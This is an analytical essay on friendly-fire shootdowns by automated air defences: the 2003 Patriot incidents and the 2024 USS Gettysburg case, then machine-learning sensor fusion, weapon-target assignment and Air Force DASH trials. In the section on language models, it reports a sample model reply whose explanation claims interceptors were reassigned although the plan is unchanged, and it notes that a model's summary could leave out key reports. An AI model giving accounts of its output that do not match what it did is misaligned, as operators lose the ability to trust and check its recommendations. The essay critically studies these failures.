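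Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three of 12, because it includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. The lower figure is the better measure of Patriot's mistaken shots, since the battery did not fire at the F-16.

### Can people supervise an automatic battery?

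In Hawley's view, the Army had been heading for such an accident for years. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where many more objects could be mistaken for missiles. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in official guidance not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Army used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and became very confident in it. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

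Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, the problem was neither fully fixed nor covered in operator training. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, including greater use of artificial intelligence. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors in the meantime, and never tested whether they could.

Hawley doubts that they could have done so reliably. Automation turns operators into monitors, and people are bad at staying alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. The general who requested the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something goes wrong, operators who have only been watching take longer to notice it and to work out what is happening. They also get less practice controlling the system themselves. Routine drills do little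 to prepare them for the unusual situations that most need their judgement. Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to ask people to reliably supervise a complex, nearly autonomous system.

Requiring a person to approve each shot does not fully solve the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. Such uncritical reliance on a machine's output is called automation bias.

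The main argument for automatic operation is that missile defence leaves no time for anything else. CSET cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default, partly because operators have very little time once the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers about ten kilometres in ten seconds. If several arrive together, a crew that examines each one may let some through. In 2003, commanders also feared that Iraqi missiles would carry chemical warheads.

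Hawley largely accepts this. He supports highly automated defences against saturation attacks, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause it to fail. This risk may have arisen the day after the F/A-18 was lost. According to Riggs, the battery near the front had lost contact with the command centre, and its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. Sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, so holding back was the right decision, but the same distrust could have stopped the crew from firing at a real missile.

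The time argument justifies having an automatic mode, but it is a much weaker defence of how the Army used it in 2003. As Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out, automation would have made more sense under heavy missile fire, and there were only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was not facing a ballistic missile, even according to its own display. If the British figure is right, the crew had a minute, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the battery near the front believed that a missile was seconds from hitting it. The battery that checked the data was further back and had more time.

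The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. *Machine Failing* doubts that even operators with more experience would have reduced the risk substantially, because the identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. The southern battery's decision to hold fire counts against this view, although it is one case and the account rests on unnamed sources. It suggests that operators can correct the software if they have time to look and some evidence that the software has not already used.

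### Explanations and repairs

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the F/A-18 engagement after launch. Hawley attributed the recommendation to hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. A reprimand would not have fixed the false tracks or the design of the automatic mode.

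McCarthy's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examines causes of the Tornado shootdown throughout the chain of command, using a systems-theoretic method that treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety limits at several levels of an organisation. The battery relied on a single means of identification, and its battalion allowed this. The battalion also did not tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria to the threats expected in Iraq, although it could have sent the narrower criteria by radio for the crew to enter by hand. The air command's approach procedures for Ali Al Salem did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Royal Air Force wing had checked only one IFF mode on the ground, and nobody reported the missing replies in flight.

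These decisions left the battery and the Tornado each relying on equipment that the other could not check. McCarthy recommends that the Army reconsider letting batteries operate without a data link where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. McCarthy also recommends IFF checks whenever an aircraft passes to a new controller, and flight routes that account for missile batteries. The thesis is based on published summaries, so McCarthy can identify poor coordination between the land and air commands but can't explain why their liaison staff failed to prevent it.

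Soon after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's engagement authority, even for self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. As Hawley points out, there is often too little time to ask for permission to engage a ballistic missile, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017. In Britain, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

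The Army tested revised Patriot software and a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center in an operational trial that ended in 2006. The center would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. According to Hawley, the trial still produced far too many simulated friendly-fire incidents and conditions that led to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly correlated tracks and lost network connections. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. The request to release the software to the field nevertheless left the human-performance problems largely unaddressed.

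Crews now learn to question Patriot's classifications and practise on situations like those of 2003. But Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and soldiers still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. *Machine Failing* adds that the reforms did not change how the Army buys software, so contractors still largely finish a design before operators can try it, and by then major changes are expensive. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned.

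## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and fired at a second. The cruiser had far more sources of information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. It had Link 16, CEC, an IFF system and a powerful radar, and an early-warning aircraft was flying overhead. But several of these were working badly, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system had failed.

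The carrier and its escorts were in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there with missiles and drones. Gettysburg directed the group's air defence. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year after the shootdown, and no published account of it mentions machine learning.

### Two missiles in 92 seconds

Press accounts disagree on when the cruiser fired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts it shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December. The investigation, as reported by Marine Corps Times, puts it at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (UTC) on 21 December, which is about 2:25 a.m. the next day in Yemen. The table uses the investigation's times, assuming that those for earlier events are also in Zulu.

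| Time on 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches strikes on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. | Link 16 goes down |
| Just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 comes back |
| 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the first F/A-18. Staff of the strike group see signs of a mistake |
| 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the second F/A-18 |
| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's watch officer has still given no order to cease fire |

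The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The strike group reassigned some of its jets to defend against the incoming drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

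When the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

The first F/A-18 was serving as a tanker. Its two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them they ejected, and rescuers picked them up from the sea. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. They accelerated, and the missile burned out its motor before passing one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as about 100 feet.

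According to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), the two shots were 92 seconds apart. The cruiser was close to firing at a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort".

Others in the strike group had evidence of the mistake almost immediately. At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on the object that the cruiser had labelled a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if those calls were warnings from people without the authority to give the order.

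Investigators also concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports. The admiral would have had 92 seconds to learn of the mistake, contact the cruiser and get its crew to respond, which was possible but left very little margin. Someone aboard the cruiser gave the warning that worked.

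### What was degraded

Four sources of information were impaired on the night or shortly before it:

- Link 16: Investigators found that the cruiser's connection had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and had dropped out many times, including for three hours that evening. They also noted a problem with the messages in which aircraft report their own position and identity.
- IFF: Watchstanders described several intermittent faults. The display showed stale replies, or showed none in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. Sometimes the system failed to correlate replies with CEC's tracks, or produced tracks that spiralled.
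- The ship's own radar: A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the SPY-1 air-search radar until shortly before the shots.
- The airborne radar: The E-2D early-warning aircraft had trouble with its radar.

Some of these problems had existed for months before the shootdown. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system, which affected functions including identification, mutual tracking and weapons coordination.

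The failure to correlate IFF with CEC matters most for networked fire control. If a jet's replies never reach its composite track, the track carries no friendly label, and the crew sees an unknown aircraft even though the jet answered every query correctly and the cruiser received its replies.

A stale reply can have a similar effect. If a jet is flying at 130 metres per second and the display still shows its reply from 30 seconds ago, the friendly mark will be almost four kilometres from the radar track. Software or a tired operator may take them for two objects, only one of them friendly.

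The reduced radar coverage may have made this worse. A system that has tracked a jet continuously since take-off can keep the friendly label it gave the jet at the start. If the system loses the track and picks the jet up again later, it has to identify it from scratch. Gaps in coverage commonly cause identification to be lost this way, but public accounts do not establish whether this happened to the two F/A-18s.

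### Why a hidden failure is worse than a known one

Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. That belief mattered because a missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence of an aircraft's identity when the crew's own equipment is faulty.

Suppose that a crew sees an unknown object, and that in the circumstances five out of six such objects are friendly aircraft and one is a missile. A missile never answers an IFF query, while a friendly aircraft fails to answer 2 per cent of the time when the system works. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison. The chance that a silent object is a missile is

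(1/6) / (1/6 + 5/6 × m),

where m is the share of friendly aircraft that appear silent.

| State of the IFF system | Friendly aircraft that appear silent | Chance that a silent object is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 91% |
| Failing half the time | 51% | 28% |
| Dead | 100% | 17% |

A crew that knows its IFF has failed can infer nothing from the lack of a reply. Its estimate of the chance that the object is a missile stays at 17 per cent, and it has good reason to look for other evidence. A crew that doesn't know its IFF has an intermittent fault will believe that the object is almost certainly a missile, when the true chance is about one in four.

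By this arithmetic, a dead system that the crew believes is working is even worse than an intermittent one, but a dead system is much easier to notice. If no aircraft has answered all evening, someone will probably ask why. An intermittent system gives correct answers often enough to pass a casual check, so the crew keeps trusting it.

Two hidden failures reinforce each other. Suppose friendly aircraft also report their positions over Link 16, with the same chances of a missing report. If an object neither answers IFF nor appears in the Link 16 reports, a crew that trusts both systems will put the chance that it is a missile at 99.8 per cent. If each system is independently failing half the time, the true chance is about 43 per cent. A crew that fired would then be more likely than not to hit a friendly aircraft, although the same evidence would strongly justify firing if both systems were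 working.

How long a fault stays hidden also makes a large difference. If a function fails once per 100 hours of operation and the crew learns of it within five minutes, the crew relies on a broken function about 0.08 per cent of the time. If the fault goes unnoticed for ten hours, that rises to about 9 per cent. If two such functions fail independently, the same delay raises the share of time in which both are broken without the crew knowing from less than a millionth to almost 1 per cent. Prompt warnings could therefore greatly improve safety even if the equipment failed just as often.

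Several watchstanders on Gettysburg told investigators that IFF problems were frequent, but according to TWZ, nobody properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch took over in the combat information centre while the jets were returning, and its operators did not know IFF had malfunctioned. Link 16 had been back for more than two hours by then, which may have made it easier to assume everything was working.

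Knowing about a loss helps only if the crew then acts differently, for example by checking with the carrier by voice before firing at an unknown object on a route that friendly aircraft use. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado must have known it had no data link to its headquarters, yet it fired under its normal rules. A voice check takes time that a crew may not have, so total loss is dangerous too, but a commander can at least plan for it.

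A simple cross-check that did not depend on the cruiser's IFF or radar was available in principle. A carrier's crew knows how many aircraft have launched and how many have landed. If six are still airborne and the cruiser's display shows two, either the display or the belief that everyone has landed must be wrong.

A learned classifier placed in this chain would have the same problem. If engineers trained it on recordings from ships with working IFF, it would learn to treat a missing reply as strong evidence of a hostile object, as in the first row of the table. To avoid this, the classifier would also need information about the condition of each input. The IFF software would have to report that its replies were stale, and on Gettysburg this kind of information did not reach the people who needed it.

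### Seven days out of 45

The crew also had little practice working with the rest of the strike group. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A planned ten-day exercise for the whole group had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that there had been no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

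The cruiser rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strikes, and took no part in planning them. The carrier's air wing wrote an air-defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and it did not reach every unit. Members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the strike would take place or how the jets would leave and return. Some had been on duty for more than nine hours.

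These gaps made the equipment faults more dangerous. A crew that knows the return plan can recognise a jet from its time and route even when IFF fails. Without the plan, it depends more heavily on electronic identification, which had failed on Gettysburg. More joint training would probably also have exposed the faults earlier, since a failure to correlate with CEC is easiest to notice when there are other units and known friendly aircraft to compare with.

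### The finding against the captain

Investigators concluded that, given the "totality of information available", the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly but does not list them. Speed may have been one, since a jet preparing to land usually flies much more slowly than a cruise missile.

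The Navy's public summary focuses almost entirely on human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (subordinates speaking up firmly when they see a mistake) and of cohesion in the strike group, but does not mention the system faults. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, yet lists malfunctions of the IFF system and the E-2D's radar among the causes. The first statement may refer only to hardware in the narrow sense. The investigation itself includes the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown.

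Navy officials were more open about the equipment when they briefed reporters. One said the IFF interoperability fault affected ships "across the board", not just the cruiser. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. That sum covers Aegis deficiencies in general, not this fault alone. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives.

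There is a reasonable case for holding the captain responsible. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region, and the software fault was widespread, yet only Gettysburg is known to have shot down a US jet, so the fault alone was evidently not enough to cause a shootdown. Investigators also held that the captain could have understood and mitigated both the equipment problems and the crew's lack of proficiency. A captain who knows IFF is unreliable can order extra checks before the shooting starts, when there is plenty of time. The second shot is harder to defend than the first, because by then a friendly crew had ejected and others in the group could see the mistake.

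But the comparison with other ships is weaker than it looks, because they may not have faced the same combination of reduced radar coverage, a faulty airborne radar, a change of watch and friendly jets returning during an attack. The public also doesn't know how often other ships came close to firing at friendly aircraft. In February 2024, during the same conflict, a German warship that did not use Aegis fired at a US drone and missed because of a technical malfunction.

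The "totality of information" standard also needs care because information can be available on a ship without reaching the captain, and an investigator with months to assemble it will see a pattern that was much less clear during the attack. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism may be fair, but the Navy had given them the technology to rely on, and the operators on watch had received no warning about it. The investigators also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him.

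The evidence best supports a shared failure in which the captain made the last and most visible error. When the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, signed off on the investigation, he accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. Unlike the sailors on watch, someone at his level could have seen the recurring faults, the missed training and the intensity of the fighting together. The Navy replaced the captain in January 2025 but has published no disciplinary measures, and The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check what was on the captain's screen when he decided to fire.

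Replacing a captain would have left the same software on the other ships. The more useful finding for safety assurance is that a fault in how IFF worked with other systems had spread through the fleet and was still there when ships went into combat. This type of fault was familiar, because land-based tests of battle groups had found mismatches among IFF systems by 2001.

### Friendly-fire losses in 2026

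US forces have lost more aircraft to friendly fire since the Iran war began in late February 2026. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March, according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). About a month later, a surface-to-air missile shot down one of the pilots again over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). Neither report gives a technical cause for the Kuwaiti shootdowns.

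On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. US Central Command first said it was investigating the cause. Two days later, it said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Central Command did not say whether a weapon had hit the F-16, and its full investigation continues. The Pentagon also announced that it would now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

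Iranian sources gave conflicting explanations. According to Anews' *US F-16 jet struck by a missile fired by another US jet* (2026), the semi-official Mehr news agency first credited an Iranian air-defence system. Iran's top joint military command then said that another F-16 had fired the missile, and blamed misidentification by Central Command's command centre and a malfunction in guidance and control systems. The US assessment supports the claim that another US aircraft was involved, but does not support either of the causes Iran alleged. Nothing published so far shows whether a data link, an IFF fault or any form of AI contributed to the losses over Kuwait or near Hormuz.

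## Trials in which machine learning fuses sensor data and recommends weapons

Since 2025, the US Air Force and several manufacturers have been testing software, some of it built with machine learning, that fuses sensor data or recommends weapons. Their published results mostly cover speed. They include a few figures on how many recommendations were usable, but almost nothing on what the software does when an object has been misidentified, as happened in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns.

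### How learned fusion works

To build a learned classifier, engineers collect recordings of known objects, such as radar tracks labelled as airliners, fighters or cruise missiles. They then adjust the numerical settings of a neural network until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The same approach can help at several steps of sensor fusion:

- Detection: A conventional detector reports an object when an echo is stronger than a set threshold. A learned detector can use the pattern over several sweeps, so it may pick out a weak echo that moves steadily among stronger echoes from waves.
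- Classification: A handwritten rule might test speed and height. A network can weigh dozens of features together, including how the echo flickers as the object turns.
- Correlation: A conventional test compares the distance between two tracks with their expected errors. A network trained on pairs of tracks with known answers can use other features too, and it estimates the probability that a new pair is one object.

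If two aircraft fly 300 metres apart and each radar has a typical error of 500 metres, distance alone cannot reliably separate them. A neural network may still tell them apart if one is turning or has a stronger echo. Engineers could also write a test for these differences by hand, but only for the situations they foresee.

Designers also have to choose whether to combine sensor data before or after classification. A single network trained on radar and infrared data together can learn patterns that neither sensor would reveal alone. But if the radar data were almost always clear in the recordings, the network may learn to rely mostly on radar and do badly when jamming removes it. Engineers can reduce this problem by withholding one sensor's data during part of the training. Alternatively, classifying each sensor's data separately and then combining the results makes it easier to test each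 classifier and switch off a faulty one. The combined result will be overconfident, though, if two classifiers used the same radar track and the software treats them as independent, just as double counting made position estimates overconfident.

### What a confidence score measures

A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its answer. A typical network first computes a raw score for each class, then raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. If the raw scores are 5 for missile, 1 for fighter and 0 for airliner, the confidence in "missile" is

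e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 148.4 / 152.1 = 98 per cent.

This calculation only compares the listed classes with each other. If the object is a type of drone that was not in the training data, the network still divides 100 per cent among missile, fighter and airliner. A score of 98 per cent for "missile" then means that this class fits much better than the other two, but it may still fit poorly.

Engineers can add a separate test that measures how much an input differs from the training data, but they have to choose the threshold for rejecting it. A strict threshold will reject the new drone, but also a damaged friendly jet flying home slowly at low altitude. A loose one may let both through to the classifier.

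Scores can also be misleading for familiar objects. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 95 per cent of the objects it scores at 95 per cent are what it says they are. Suppose engineers calibrate one on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft. Missiles will then get a score of 95 per cent for "missile" 19 times as often as aircraft do. If the crew uses the classifier where there are 99 aircraft for every missile, the odds that an object with that score is a missile are 19 to 99, or a chance of about 16 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know the new proportions, but early in a war nobody knows them well.

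An opponent can raise a classifier's error rate by choosing its inputs. If the classifier gets 1 per cent of ordinary tracks wrong in testing, an opponent who discovers which ones can imitate them repeatedly, and the error rate on those imitations may approach 100 per cent. Using different kinds of sensors gives some protection, because a decoy that looks like a missile on radar may look wrong in infrared.

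### When several classifiers make the same mistake

An obvious precaution is to use three classifiers and compare their answers. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million cases. If their errors are almost entirely shared, all three are wrong nearly 1 per cent of the time, and the second and third classifiers add almost nothing.

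Even a small proportion of errors with a shared cause makes the three classifiers much less reliable in combination. The middle row of this table assumes that a tenth of each classifier's errors come from a cause that affects all three.

| Errors shared | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Nearly all | Nearly 1% | About 1% |

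If a tenth of the errors are shared, unanimous mistakes are about a thousand times as common as they would be if all errors were independent. A majority vote still cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent if errors were independent.

Classifiers can share errors in many ways. Three companies may train their networks on the same government recordings, including any wrong labels. They may start from the same publicly available network, or take their input from the same misaligned radar. Some objects are also hard to classify. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, descending fast towards a battery, could mislead software from any supplier.

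Ships on a network may run identical copies of a classifier on the same composite track, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. Testers have to run all the classifiers on the same objects to measure how much their errors overlap, because this cannot be calculated from their separate error rates.

### Choosing a weapon for each threat

Weapon-target assignment begins with a list of threats that the software takes as given. In the standard version of the problem, each threat has a value V for the damage it could do, and each interceptor has a probability p of hitting it. The software looks for the plan with the lowest expected loss:

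expected loss = sum over all threats of V × (the chance that every weapon assigned to it misses).

If two interceptors miss independently, the chance that both miss is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of hitting. Assuming independence can be too optimistic, because two interceptors guided by the same bad track may well miss together.

In a hypothetical case, two threats have values of 10 and 6. Interceptor A hits the first with a probability of 0.8 and the second with 0.7, while interceptor B hits them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. If the defenders fire both interceptors, they can assign them to the threats in four ways.

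| Plan | Loss from first threat | Loss from second threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at first, B at second | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 4.4 |
| B at first, A at second | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Both at first | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Both at second | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72 | 10.72 |

The best plan is to fire A at the first threat and B at the second, which leaves an expected loss of 4.4.

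If the first "threat" is actually a misidentified friendly aircraft, the optimiser cannot detect the error and assigns its best weapon to that aircraft, with an 80 per cent chance of hitting it. That leaves only interceptor B for the real threat, so the expected loss from that threat is 2.4, compared with 0.72 if both interceptors had been used against it. The friendly aircraft could plausibly receive a high threat value, since a jet returning to its carrier flies straight towards the most valuable ship in the group.

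The standard formula has no term for shooting down a friendly aircraft, but designers can add one. Let q be the probability that the first object is hostile, and let the loss of a friendly aircraft count as 50. Firing A at the first object and B at the second then has an expected loss of

10q × 0.2 + 50 × (1 − q) × 0.8 + 2.4,

while firing both at the second has an expected loss of 10q + 0.72. The first plan is better only if q is above about 87 per cent. How many points to assign to a friendly aircraft is a judgement for commanders, and the threshold moves with it.

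This is an improvement, but it depends on an accurate q. If the software uses the uncorrected confidence of 95 per cent from the earlier example, it will recommend firing at the first object. If the true probability is 16 per cent, that plan has an expected loss of about 36, compared with about 2 for leaving the object alone. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the error is in its input.

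Finding the best plan also becomes difficult as the numbers of interceptors and targets grow. With ten interceptors that can each go to any of ten targets, there are ten billion plans. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) explain in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that practical systems usually simplify the problem by giving each pairing of interceptor and target a fixed score and adding the scores up. If there are as many interceptors as targets, the Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s, is then guaranteed to find the plan with the best total. The simplification ignores how weapons affect each other's usefulness. In the example above, B reduces the expected loss from the first threat by 5 if it fires alone, but only by 1 if A fires too.

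### Language models in weapon assignment

Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center instead did the assignment with a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text. They tried this because conventional methods need hand-set weights for distance, closing speed and priority, and weights that suit one attack may not suit another. A language model could perhaps weigh these factors from a description of the situation.

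The trial used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each round, a program put the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities of the defended sites into a text prompt and asked the model to list one target per interceptor. Conventional guidance steered the interceptors between rounds.

In the two-dimensional simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets that did not manoeuvre. The interceptors hit every target before it reached a site. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that the conventional methods performed comparably, but they give no comparative figures and leave thorough benchmarking to future work.

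The result is weak evidence that the model can assign weapons, because the program gave it an initial plan that was either random or produced by the Hungarian algorithm. The prompt also included an instruction to keep the previous plan unless a change was clearly advantageous. With targets on steady courses, a good initial plan probably stays good, so a program that copied the previous plan might have done just as well. The study does not include that comparison, or separate results for the random initial plans.

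The paper lists interpretability among the method's advantages, but the explanation in its sample model reply does not match the plan. According to the explanation, interceptors 4 and 8 have been reassigned to deal with the most important threat, yet the list is identical to the previous one. An operator who read only the explanation would believe that the plan had changed. The paper presents the reply as an example of a potential response, so it may not come from an actual run.

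The safeguards are sensible but limited. If a reply is malformed, the program asks the model again, and after repeated errors or a timeout it switches to a conventional solver. But it also changes any target number outside the valid range to one inside it, so a reply naming a nonexistent target can become an order against a real one. The program also checks that every target has an interceptor, which would catch some of these cases. The solver needs very little computing time for ten interceptors, so the program could run it in every round and flag any large difference between its plan and the model's.

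Each query took one to two seconds. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 250 to 500 metres in that time, so the delay is acceptable for assigning weapons but too long for guiding them. Current language models are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini and would probably do better, but a stronger model would not fix the comparison. In this simulation, the central coordinator had full knowledge of every object, and none of the ten targets was a friendly aircraft.

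Language models also have a supporting role in live exercises. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, soldiers used Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for processing battlefield data. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), its interface uses Anthropic's language model Claude, which lets operators ask questions and get summaries in plain English. An Army officer said that one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier, though this comparison was recalled from memory and not measured. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it, but the model's summary can still influence such a decision, for instance by omitting a report that would have made the officer hesitate.

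### The Air Force's two-week sprints

The most informative public trials are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a team of military programmers write software for one type of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them with targets, then test the software in a simulated campaign. In 2026 the Air Force also held a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which combined several types of decision.

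The table gives the main official figures. The Air Force has not named the companies or said which tools used machine learning and which used rules or optimisation.

| Event | Decision | Speed | Usable recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible against an object | Seven times faster | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits a target | Under 10 seconds | Errors on par with people; about 70% valid for one company |
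| DASH 3, September 2025 | A complete plan of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All of these in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Possible actions and plans | No figure | No figure |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the new tools. The unaided baseline makes the trial more useful than a demonstration, although the crews had also had some practice by the second phase. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that includes the host squadron. If "on par" in the article refers to the error rate, the number of invalid solutions also tripled.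 For example, a crew that previously got 9 valid solutions and 1 invalid one would now get 27 valid and 3 invalid.

DASH 2 came closest to weapon-target assignment. The tools ranked the available weapons for an already identified target. The scenario mostly involved attacking an enemy rather than defending against missiles, but the options included destroyers and missile-defence batteries.

Accounts of the results differ considerably. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, 2025) reports a 30-fold increase in options, with accuracy on par with human performance. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (DefenseScoop, 2025) quotes John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel in charge, as saying recommendations came 16 times faster. A few weeks later, Major General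 Robert Claude told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes for three.

The software was 120 times faster by the general's numbers. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per plan and gets a factor of 400. Ten plans against three is about a 3-fold increase in options, not 30-fold. The general may have been describing one run and the colonel an average, but neither account explains the difference. Quoting any of these factors as the speed-up from AI would be a mistake.

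The accounts also differ in tone about the quality of the plans. The general said that they "weren't necessarily completely viable", which is consistent with their being as accurate as people's plans if those often failed too. The official figures include a rise in one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 to more than 90 per cent, which the Air Force expected from a single correction to the algorithm but had not measured.

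The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of a bad match, in which the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target. The headline's word "hallucinations" means invented output, so it doesn't really fit an error of omission. If the software ignores cloud, the first ten options on its list may all depend on infrared, in which case going down the list will not help the operator.

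Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. No operator can read them all, so the quality of the top few matters much more than the total number. The Air Force has not published the quality of those top solutions separately.

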